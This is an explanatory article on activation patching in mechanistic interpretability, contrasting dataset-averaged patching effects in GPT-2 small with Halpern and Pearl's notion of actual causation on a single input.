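# Dataset-averaged patching effects and actual causation on a single input

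## Activation patching and two kinds of causal claim

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, the value that some part computed. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces that part's activation with the saved one, and checks how the output changes. The method, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through the workings of its parts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) still counts it among the standard tools for locating the activations that cause a behaviour.

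Published patching studies usually patch the same part of a network on hundreds of inputs and report the mean change, which supports the general claim that this part matters for the task. Someone investigating a single odd output wants to know what caused it on that run. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl call causes of this second kind actual causes and give an influential definition of them. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because the same experiment on the same components can be used as evidence for both.

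### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads from the stream and adds something to it.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, it can copy information about a name near the beginning of a sentence to the position of the last word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. If *x* is the stream as it enters an attention layer and *h*₁(*x*),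 *h*₂(*x*), … are the outputs of that layer's heads, the stream leaves the layer as *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … . After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every text token in its vocabulary. The higher a text token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Since the stream is a running sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution with another. The later layers then compute from the altered sum as usual. In patching, a component is anything that can be swapped this way: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or an edge (the connection between two components).

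### Three runs on one sentence

The best-studied test case is indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues devised for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). One prompt in the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". Because the subject, John, appears twice, a model can solve the task by finding the names and choosing the one that appears only once.

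GPT-2 small is good at this, but its measured accuracy depends on the scoring. On 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time. Mueller and colleagues used a harder test, which requires the correct name to rank above every other text token in the vocabulary, and the model passed on 92 percent of their prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent. In all three results, the model gets some prompts wrong, and a statement about "the task" covers those prompts too.

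Patching experiments usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The experiment on one sentence takes three runs.

1. The clean run. The model reads the clean prompt, the one whose output needs explaining, and the researcher saves the activations. The logit difference is positive because the model favours Mary.
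2. The corrupted run. The model reads an altered version, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Now the right answer is John. Measured the same way as before, Mary minus John, the logit difference is negative.
3. The patched run. The model reads one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value it had on the other prompt. Everything downstream of the component recomputes.

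TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the software library, uses a sentence much like the one above ("When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"). The logit difference is 3.34 on this sentence, which makes Mary about 28 times as probable as John, and −3.20 on the corrupted version, so the two runs differ by about 6.5. Suppose a researcher writes one head's corrupted value into the clean run and the logit difference falls from 3.34 to 1.34. The per-example effect of that head, meaning the drop in the metric from patching one component on one pair of prompts, is then 2, a little under a third of the difference between the runs.

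Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general form, under the name of indirect effect:

m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

Here m is the metric, x the input, V the component, v the value V takes on x without intervention, and v′ the replacement. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the component's value. Both terms contain the same x, so the quantity is defined for one input and one replacement value. Averaging is a separate, optional step.

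The logit difference has some advantages over probability and accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that it cancels effects that raise both names' logits equally, such as those of components that only detect that a name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so the amount a component adds to Mary's lead depends little on what the other components add. Probability is less linear, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy is cruder still, because it misses even a large contribution if the answer stays the same.

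For a question about one run, though, the yes-or-no measure has some merit, because we often want to explain why the model answered "Mary". A component may shift the scores without producing a flip, a change in the answer itself. If the logit difference turns negative, Mary can no longer be the top choice, but a flip can also occur while the difference stays positive. On another prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, the model gives Mary a probability of 70 percent, and the runner-up is "the", slightly ahead of John. A patch could push Mary below "the" and change the answer while Mary still led John.

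Patching results also depend on the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark supplies eight altered versions of every indirect object prompt. One swaps the second "John" for "Mary", as above. Another puts a third name there ("Bob gave an apple to"), which leaves no repeated name and no right answer. Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A head that registered only that some name occurs twice would do the same thing on the original prompt and the "Mary" version, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model relied on it. Patching with the "Bob" version would reveal it. A patching result therefore always explains a contrast, such as why the model answers Mary rather than John, or why it answers Mary rather than having no clear answer. The corruption method matters too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation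 Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping the repeated name with adding random noise to the model's representation of it. Averaged over 500 prompts, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

### Noising and denoising

The model can read either prompt in the patched run of step 3. Noising writes a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising writes a clean value into the corrupted run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda define patching as denoising, as does *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts. They divide the recovery by the full distance between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery.

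Noising and denoising can give quite different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up toy circuit. (A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.) A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any one of them loses "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head isn't enough because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron is, because its clean value already contains what the head and the words contributed.

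The toy circuit works like an AND gate, since the neuron needs both inputs. An OR gate behaves the opposite way. If either of two heads can supply the name, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one does nothing because the other is still there. Real models contain arrangements of roughly this kind. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small that hardly contribute to the answer until a researcher disables the heads that normally supply it, and then supply it instead. This causes masking, in which patching a component alone doesn't reveal its role because other components make up for it. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues in which the backups made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the original component's role was still visible but looked much less important than it was.

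Indirect object identification partly obscures the difference between the two directions, because swapping the second name gives another valid prompt for the same task. The post *how to think about activation patching* notes that either sentence could serve as the clean one. The directions still test different things about a given run. Noising starts from the actual run and shows what the output would have been if one component had behaved differently. This has the same form as the but-for test in law, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Denoising starts from a different run, with another prompt and another answer, and tests what would restore the first answer.

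### General claims and claims about one run

Philosophers distinguish type causality from actual, or token, causality. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a type-causal claim about smoking and lung cancer in general, while "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is an actual-causal claim about David. Halpern (2015) introduces the distinction with nearly the same pair of examples in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013) draw the same distinction in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, where actual causation holds between particular events in a concrete scenario and type causation holds between kinds of event in kinds of scenario.

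Philosophers use "token" for a single occurrence of something, so a sentence that uses the word "the" twice contains two tokens of it. This sense is unrelated to the text tokens that a language model reads. A token-level claim is a causal claim about one particular run, however many text tokens that run contains, and a type-level claim is a general causal claim about a kind of case.

Wang and colleagues patched heads in GPT-2 small on many random prompts, restricting each patch to the head's direct path to the output. The average logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output, so the team named them name mover heads. The experiment is good evidence for the type-level claim that head 9.9 matters for indirect object identification. But the token-level claim that head 9.9 caused the model to answer "Mary" when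 it read the sentence about the apple could still be false, just as smoking can cause cancer in general while a particular smoker's cancer was caused by asbestos. Perhaps head 9.9 contributed little on this sentence and other heads copied the name to the output.

The comparison with smoking is imperfect because nobody can rerun David's life without the cigarettes, so a judgement about him has to rely heavily on evidence about other people. A researcher, however, can run GPT-2 small on the same sentence as often as they like, changing one head and leaving everything upstream of it unchanged. According to Mueller and colleagues' survey, a network's computation graph is the full causal graph from its inputs to its outputs, which is more than anyone has for a human body. Researchers can therefore experiment on a single prompt, and they average over many because they want generality.

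The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) adds a second division to the two kinds of claim discussed so far, making four kinds, and this division matters for patching. Some causal claims link things that happen, which the entry calls constants, as in "the drought caused the famine." Others link quantities that could take various values, which it calls variables, as in "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows." The entry reserves "causation" for relations between constants and "influence" for relations between variables. Either relation can hold between tokens or between types. The claim about my plant is about tokens, while a claim that watering affects growth in plants generally would be about types. Here are the four kinds, each illustrated with a claim about head 9.9.

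| | Tokens (this run) | Types (runs of this kind) |
|---|---|---|
| **Constants** | Token causation: head 9.9's output caused the answer "Mary" on this prompt. | Type causation: copying by head 9.9 causes correct answers on indirect object prompts. |
| **Variables** | Token influence: what head 9.9 writes on this prompt influences how far Mary leads John. | Type influence: what head 9.9 writes influences how far the indirect object leads the subject on such prompts. |

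An averaged patching result belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. It relates two variables, the component's activation and the logit difference, across the kind of prompt the researcher sampled. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results depend on a distribution of prompts and do not describe behaviour outside it, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise treats the reported metric as an average over a population of intervention tests. A verdict about what caused one answer belongs in the top left cell. Moving from the averaged result to that verdict takes two steps, from many runs to one and from a shift in the scores to the occurrence of an answer.

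The per-example effect, in the bottom left, falls between them. It concerns a single run but measures how far a score moved, and a head can move the score by 2 on a prompt where the model would have answered "Mary" anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theories of token causation built on causal models nearly always start from influence between token variables, then add conditions that a variable's value must meet to count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition is one such set. Philosophers disagree about whether type-level or token-level causal facts are more fundamental, or whether neither is.

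It can be hard to tell from a patching plot whether it shows effects on a single input or averages over a dataset. The TransformerLens tutorial includes a grid showing how much each layer and position matters, with the words of a single sentence about John, Mary and the shops along the bottom. The tutorial warns that the values are means over eight prompts, so they may not describe what happened when the model read that sentence. Even before patching, the logit differences on these prompts range from 1.72, for a sentence about Dan and Sid, to 5.77, for one about Martin and Amy. When does a mean over such prompts support a claim about what caused the answer on one of them, and when do findings about single prompts support a claim about the task?

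## What an averaged patching effect measures and what it hides

A researcher who patches one head on five hundred prompts gets one number per prompt and usually publishes the mean. Whether that mean supports a claim about any one prompt depends on how the numbers are spread around it.

### From one pair of prompts to an average

In patching, the replacement value in the indirect effect comes from a corrupted prompt, so the per-example effect depends on the component and on both prompts. Write *c* for the component, *x* and *x*′ for the clean and corrupted prompts, and *c*(*x*′) for the component's activation on the corrupted one. With m again as the metric, the effect is

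e(*c*, *x*, *x*′) = m(*x*) − m(*x* | do(*c* = *c*(*x*′)))

With the logit difference as the metric, a positive effect means that the component's clean activation produced a larger logit difference in Mary's favor than its corrupted activation would have. A negative effect means that it produced a smaller one. Papers use different sign conventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtract the clean result from the patched one, so they give a negative score to a head that supports the answer.

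The averaged effect is the expected value of the per-example effect:

μ(*c*) = E[e(*c*, *x*, *x*′)], with the pair (*x*, *x*′) drawn from a distribution D

Nobody can run every pair in D, so the researcher draws a few hundred and takes the ordinary mean of their effects. D is a joint distribution over clean and corrupted prompts, so two researchers who pair the same clean sentences with different corrupted versions can both be correct and still report different averaged effects for the same head. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a component's importance as a random variable that depends on how someone samples and corrupts the prompts, rather than as a fixed property of the component.

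*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes how researchers usually use these numbers to find a circuit. They score every edge on every example, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and rank the edges by their averages. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour on fresh prompts, generally at least 80 percent. The procedure includes no test of whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

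Zhang and Nanda used a simpler cutoff, counting a head as detected if its averaged effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. When they swapped names in the prompts and measured effects by logit difference, this rule detected only one of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small. They concluded that finding the whole circuit also requires a lot of manual inspection and path patching, which restricts a patch to chosen routes through the network.

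A patching effect can involve more than one average. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for heads that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as replacing words with their antonyms. They replaced each head's activation on corrupted prompts with its mean over clean runs and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over 50 prompts in each of 21 datasets, and then over the datasets. Because the replacement value was also a mean, it may not match the head's activation on any actual run, and no corrupted prompt was paired with a single clean one.

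Most heads in that study scored near zero, with a long tail of positive scores. Opiełka and colleagues infer that only a few heads have a measurable causal effect. That is a fair description of the averages, but a head that raised the probability by 42 percentage points in one dataset and did nothing in the other 20 would average only 2 points, close to the peak at zero.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes between a single-sentence importance score, computed from one pair of clean and corrupted inputs, and a global score averaged over many variants of the task.

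### What the average supports

If an averaged effect differs from zero, intervening on the component changes the metric on average over this kind of prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that standard patching supports claims of this form and not much more. They sort causal questions by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. Associational questions are about whether two things go together, interventional questions are about what happens if someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

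The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher replaces an activation and the refusal rate changes, that is interventional evidence. If a user got the model to comply with one particular prompt, asking what change to the activations would have made it refuse that prompt is a counterfactual question.

In symbols, Joshi and colleagues take patching to establish that

E[p(*y* | do(*h* = *h*̃), *x*)] ≠ E[p(*y* | *x*)]

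where *y* is the output, *h* is the set of activations under study, *h*̃ is the replacement, and both expectations run over prompts. A claim that the component was necessary on one prompt *x*₀ contains no expectation. It compares the output on *x*₀ with what the output on *x*₀ would have been without the component.

If the averages with and without the patch differ, the patch must change the output distribution on at least one prompt, because otherwise the averages would be equal. The difference does not show which prompts changed or how many. If the averages are equal, the patch may still have changed the output distributions on some prompts, since changes on different prompts can offset each other.

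Papers often word their findings more strongly than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5 percent could be read as claims on a higher rung than the method. Typically, researchers had intervened on a component and then wrote that it "encodes" something, or that they had found "the circuit". The figure is rough. Language models did the rating, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The share falls to 47 percent if stock phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The figure also reflects what a reader could infer from the wording, which may be more than the researchers meant.

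### Both outcomes are available

Joshi and colleagues place claims about a single prompt on the counterfactual rung and hold that standard patching doesn't reach it. This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who write that one can compute a component's exact effect on a fixed input, with a fixed corruption, by running the network.

Joshi and colleagues rely on Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals. The steps are to infer the background factors from what actually happened (abduction), change the variable of interest (action), and work out the consequences with the background factors held fixed (prediction). As an example, they ask whether a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have answered "Rome" if its layer 5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out the action step but lacks the causal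 model that abduction and prediction need.

Abduction is close to trivial in a neural network, whereas for a patient or an economy it is hard because most of the background factors are unknown. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes a small network as a causal model whose only background variable is the input, so the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output. The researcher knows the input, and the network's own weights serve as the causal model. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced therefore completes all three steps. If the model samples its words, the random draw is another background factor, and the researcher has to hold it fixed too.

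Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. For a raw activation on a fixed input, the two seem always to coincide. Their caution is more warranted for claims about human concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if its representation of honesty had been weaker, because nobody has the causal model that links such concepts to activations. They are also right that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed. An ordinary patch holds fixed only what is upstream, and holding other things fixed can give a different answer.

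Average effects are usually explained with a drug trial, but patching differs from a trial because a model can be run on the same input with and without the patch. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Investigators therefore report the average difference between the groups, which randomisation lets them estimate. The same average could come from a drug that helps everyone slightly or from one that cures a few people and does nothing for the rest.

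In a patching study, by contrast, the researcher runs each prompt both with and without the patch, so every per-example effect is available before averaging and can be kept. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, that makes 72,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. Computing the effects can take far more resources than storing them. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a single prompt of 1,024 text tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from DeepMind, each needing its own run. Averaging over a dataset multiplies that work by the number of prompts.

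### Four heads on ten prompts

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. On each of ten prompts, a model favours the right name by a logit difference of exactly 2.0, and no third word competes. A patch therefore flips the answer whenever it lowers the logit difference by more than 2.0. A researcher patches four heads, one at a time.

| Head | Per-example effects | Averaged effect | Answers flipped |
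|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on all ten prompts | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 on two prompts, 0 on eight | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 on five prompts, −2.5 on five | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 on all ten prompts | 0 | 0 |

On a plot of averaged effects, heads A and B look the same, and so do C and D. A researcher who keeps every head with an averaged effect above 0.4 would keep A and B and discard C and D. Ranking the heads by the number of flipped answers instead puts C first and ties A with D.

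Averaging dilutes head B's effect. B determines whether the model answers correctly on two prompts, but its effect on the other eight is zero, which brings the mean down to 0.5. If the dataset had contained those two prompts and 98 others on which B did nothing, the averaged effect would have been 0.05, and almost any cutoff would have removed B, even though the head and the two runs would have been the same. The averaged effect of a head like B depends heavily on how often its kind of prompt appears in the dataset, which the researcher decides.

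A head might act on two prompts and not on the rest because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, as Rai and colleagues suspect happens within many tasks. But a difference in which parts matter doesn't necessarily mean a difference in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from prompts with common text tokens and from prompts with rare ones. The circuits contained different edges, yet they worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

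Head C's effects cancel out across the dataset. On five prompts, patching it turns a lead of 2.0 into a deficit of 0.5. On the other five, patching it raises the lead to 4.5, so the head was reducing the right answer's lead there, though the model still got it right. The ten effects sum to zero. A researcher who saw only that zero would conclude that C plays no part in the task, but C has the largest effect of the four heads on eight of the ten prompts and ties with B on the other two.

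Comparing A with B shows that averaging also loses information about whether drops cross the threshold for a flip. An average drop of 0.5 from a lead of 2.0 suggests that the model loses a quarter of its lead and keeps its answer. This happens on all ten prompts in A, but on none in B. Comparing the average drop with 2.0 is different from comparing each drop with 2.0 and counting the flips.

This problem is worse in real datasets because the logit difference before patching also varies. Suppose patching a head lowered the logit difference by exactly 2 on two sentences from the TransformerLens tutorial, the one about Dan and Sid (initially 1.72) and the one about Martin and Amy (initially 5.77). The average effect would equal the effect on each prompt, but patching would push Dan and Sid's logit difference below zero and leave Martin and Amy's at 3.77.

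Readers can also make the opposite error and credit a head on prompts where it did nothing. Suppose a study correctly reports that B matters for the task, and a reader wants to know why the model answered "Mary" on one of the eight prompts where B's effect was zero. Citing B would be a mistake, at least as far as patching B alone can show. A reader who applied the study's conclusion to a random one of the ten prompts would have an 80% chance of being wrong.

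Head D's zeros are less conclusive than they look, because masking could explain them. Masking is separate from averaging and would affect the result even on a single prompt, so listing all ten of D's effects wouldn't reveal it.

### What a mean guarantees

A mean does put limits on the individual effects. Suppose no effect in the dataset is larger than *b*, and let *p* be the share of prompts whose effect is above some level *t*. Those prompts contribute at most *b* each to the average, and all the others contribute at most *t*. So

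μ ≤ *p* · *b* + (1 − *p*) · *t*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ (μ − *t*) / (*b* − *t*)

which is informative when *t* is below μ. For head B, with μ = 0.5, *b* = 2.5 and *t* = 0, at least 0.5 / 2.5 = 20 percent of the prompts must have a positive effect. That is two out of ten, exactly as many as there are. For head A the largest effect is 0.5, and the same formula gives 100 percent. So the mean together with the maximum separates two heads that the mean alone does not.

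The guarantee is much weaker for flips. In the example, a flip needs an effect larger than the model's lead of 2.0, so *t* = 2.0, and a mean of 0.5 guarantees no flips. The bound guarantees flips only when the averaged effect exceeds the lead, and even then it may guarantee few. With a mean of 2.2 and a largest effect of 4.0, at least (2.2 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 10 percent of the answers must flip, though a reader who saw an averaged drop bigger than the lead might well assume that most of them did.

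The same reasoning gives a ceiling. If no effect is lower than −*a*, then

*p* ≤ (μ + *a*) / (*t* + *a*)

If a head never works against the answer, *a* is 0, and a mean of 0.5 allows at most 25 percent of the effects to be above 2.0. If effects can be as low as −2.5, the maximum for the same mean rises to 67 percent. For a mean of zero it is 56 percent, so removing a head with an average effect of zero could flip more than half of the answers. Removing head C flips five of the ten answers, which is close to the maximum.

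The logit difference has no natural maximum, so *a* and *b* can only be found from the individual effects, and someone who has those can count the prompts directly. But a drop in probability can't exceed 100 percentage points, so a reader can work out the minimum share of prompts affected from the published mean alone. If a paper reports that patching a component lowers the probability of the right answer by 30 points on average, the drop must have been positive on at least 30 percent of the prompts tested, and above 10 points on at least (30 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 22 percent. The mean doesn't show whether a particular prompt is among them.

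### Other ways to summarise the effects

If the mean hides so much, perhaps a different summary would do better. Here are four of them for the same heads.

| Head | Mean of absolute effects | Median | Standard deviation | Share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Taking absolute values before averaging solves the problem of head C, since effects of opposite sign can no longer offset each other. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of the averaged effect, which lets effects cancel between prompts, but for their fast estimates they take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging, to make such cancellation less likely. The estimates come from attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of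 the metric, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation. This method scores every component on a pair of prompts with two forward runs and one backward run.

Taking absolute values doesn't fix dilution, so A and B still tie. It also removes the sign, which a person explaining an answer would want, because a head that supported "Mary" and a head that opposed it belong in different parts of the explanation. Estimation errors no longer cancel either, so a component with no real effect but a noisy estimate gets a positive score.

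The median is insensitive to outliers, but here the outliers may be the finding. The median effect is zero for B, C and D, so selecting heads by it would miss the two that flip answers and keep the one with a small effect on every prompt. The median is useful for describing what a head does on a typical prompt, but it is poorly suited to finding heads that have a large effect on only some prompts.

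The method of aggregating edge scores across a dataset can change the published circuit. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and changed the aggregation rule from a sum to a median while keeping the rest of the method the same. (A sum over a fixed dataset ranks edges in the same order as a mean.) The change made little difference for subject-verb agreement, where all 21 edges of the median circuit were also among the 25 edges of the sum circuit. For indirect object identification, the sum gave seven edges and the median six, and their reported overlap implies that they shared only two. Both of these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, each giving a different answer from the full model on 69 percent of the prompts, so this test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

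Counting flips comes closest to explaining why the model gave its answer. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use a similar count for whole circuits, called "hard faithfulness", which measures how often the circuit's top choice is the same as the full model's. They regard it as closer to actual behaviour than a comparison of scores. But a count of flips can't distinguish A, which contributes on every prompt, from D, which contributes on none. It may also miss heads that flip the answer only in combination. If the effects added up, patching five heads like A together would lower the logit difference by 2.5 and flip all ten answers.

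A drop in accuracy can understate the share of answers that a patch flips, because accuracy falls when the patch turns a right answer into a wrong one and rises when it does the reverse. If a dataset includes prompts that the model gets wrong, a patch could break five answers, correct five others, and leave accuracy unchanged. These flips cancel just as opposing changes in scores do, and reporting the two kinds of flip separately reveals them.

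Researchers often report the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when only the circuit is working normally. They can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average the percentages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried both on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Dividing on each prompt first gave substantially higher percentages.

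Suppose the full model's lead is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3.0 and 1.0. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 2.0 out of 2.05, or 98 percent. If we compute the percentage for each prompt first, it recovers 75 percent and 1,000 percent, which average to about 538 percent. The circuit was well off on both prompts, but its errors nearly cancel when the leads are averaged first. Miller and colleagues found a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and they recommend that researchers evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

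No single summary separates all four heads, but the mean does when paired with either the standard deviation or the share of flips. This works because the heads in the example are so simple. In general, two numbers can't replace several hundred, and neither pair would identify the two prompts on which B mattered. For a claim about a particular run, the report must give the effect on that run.

### Cancellation in real networks

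Head C is an extreme, invented example, but there is some evidence that the effects of real components can change sign. Zhang and Nanda compared patching results from swapped names and random noise. With swapped names, head 0.10 of GPT-2 small, an early head that responds to a repeated name, did not stand out as harmful. With noise, it appeared to hurt the right answer, clearly when they measured probability and more weakly when they measured the logit difference.

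Zhang and Nanda think the negative result is wrong, because Wang and colleagues had good evidence that the head helps. On normal prompts, the head attends from the second mention of the name back to the first. That pattern largely disappeared when noise was added, and Zhang and Nanda suspect the noise put the head outside its normal working conditions. Both scores were averages, so the sign of the average depended on how the researchers built their pairs. The case of head C is slightly different, because it would need a head that supports the right name in one sentence and opposes it in another under the same method of corruption.

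A component runs at every text position, so even within a single prompt it can help at one position and hurt at another. Automatic methods for finding circuits often add up an edge's scores over all positions, which gives one number per edge regardless of the prompt's length. Haklay and colleagues show how this can mislead, using three made-up edges and two positions. The first edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at the other, for a total of 0. The second scores 1 and 3, for a total of 4, and the third scores −10 and 12, for a total of 2. The first edge ranks last even though it has by far the largest effect at each position.

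Adding over positions can also overrate an edge. In their companion example, an edge that scores 1.5 at both positions totals 3, so it ranks above an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other. The sum dilutes an effect concentrated at one position, just as averaging over prompts dilutes an effect concentrated in a few prompts.

To see whether cancellation across positions matters in practice, Haklay and colleagues used attribution patching scores to rank the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification in two ways. One ranking added up the absolute values of the scores at each position. The other added the scores first, so that opposite signs could cancel, and then took the absolute value. Of the edges in the top 1 percent of one ranking, 17.1 percent were missing from the top 1 percent of the other. When they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, the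 difference was only 3.9 percent. For the top 10 percent, the figures were 12.1 and 2.3 percent. Most of the top edges were therefore the same under both rules, but changing the rule replaced far more of them than changing the data did.

Looking at a single prompt doesn't remove this kind of cancellation, which should worry people who study one run at a time. An edge can score zero on one sentence because it made two large contributions in opposite directions. Zero may be the correct total effect of patching that edge everywhere at once, but it would be false to conclude that the edge played no part in the run.

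Haklay and colleagues address this by scoring each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which attention moves information between positions. They first tested this on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Position-aware circuits were as faithful as circuits that don't distinguish positions, but had far fewer edges, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

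All the sentences in that dataset have the same length, but in ordinary text the fifth words of two sentences often play different roles. The team therefore defined schemas, which label stretches of text by their role. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another are both labeled as the subject, so the method can line them up even though one is longer.

The schemas reduce the summing but don't eliminate it, because the method still sums an edge's scores within each labelled stretch. It then averages those sums over all the examples, keeping their signs. An edge that helped at the subject in half the sentences and hurt there equally in the other half would still score zero.

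## What Halpern and Pearl's definition asks of a single run

A researcher who has measured every per-example effect can still misjudge what caused one answer. If a backup head would supply "Mary" whenever head 9.9 did not, then head 9.9 fails the but-for test even on a run where it supplied "Mary" itself. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, begin with a similar legal case. Two fires advance on a house, and the first to arrive burns it down. Most people call the first fire the cause, although the second would have destroyed the house anyway. Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it while holding chosen parts of the situation fixed.

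### Structural causal models

Halpern and Pearl's definition applies to a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value, while the values of exogenous variables come from outside the model. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) uses a forest fire as an example. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, A be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. The equation for F is F = max(L, A) if either is enough to start the fire, and F = min(L, A) if both are needed. An exogenous variable determines whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts, and the model assumes that dry wood and oxygen are present.

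A causal model M therefore consists of the two sets of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and the equations. A context u is one setting of the exogenous variables. Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program. F gets its value from L and A, but starting a fire some other way doesn't make lightning strike. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable, and we can compute these values in order.

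An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. The notation

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ

means that φ would be true in context u if someone set X to x. Take the context with both lightning and a match. If either is enough, [A ← 0](F = 1) is true, because the lightning still burns the forest. If the fire needs both, it is false.

The definition combines causal equations with the values the variables actually took. This may look circular, since the equations are already causal, but Halpern and Hitchcock answer that they don't depend on what actually happened. F = max(L, A) holds whether or not there was a fire, so we can't determine from it alone what caused one.

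### A forward pass as a causal model

Neural networks fit this format well. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) proves that any feedforward network is equivalent to a structural causal model, since each neuron's value is a function of the values in the previous layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies the same interpretation to a transformer's computation graph, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies it to individual neurons. For GPT-2 small run on the sentence about the apple, the translation is as follows.

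| Causal model | Forward pass |
|---|---|
| Context | The prompt |
| Endogenous variables | The activations, the logits and the answer |
| Equations | The network's computations, with its trained weights |
| Intervention | Overwriting an activation |
| Outcome φ | Answer = "Mary" |

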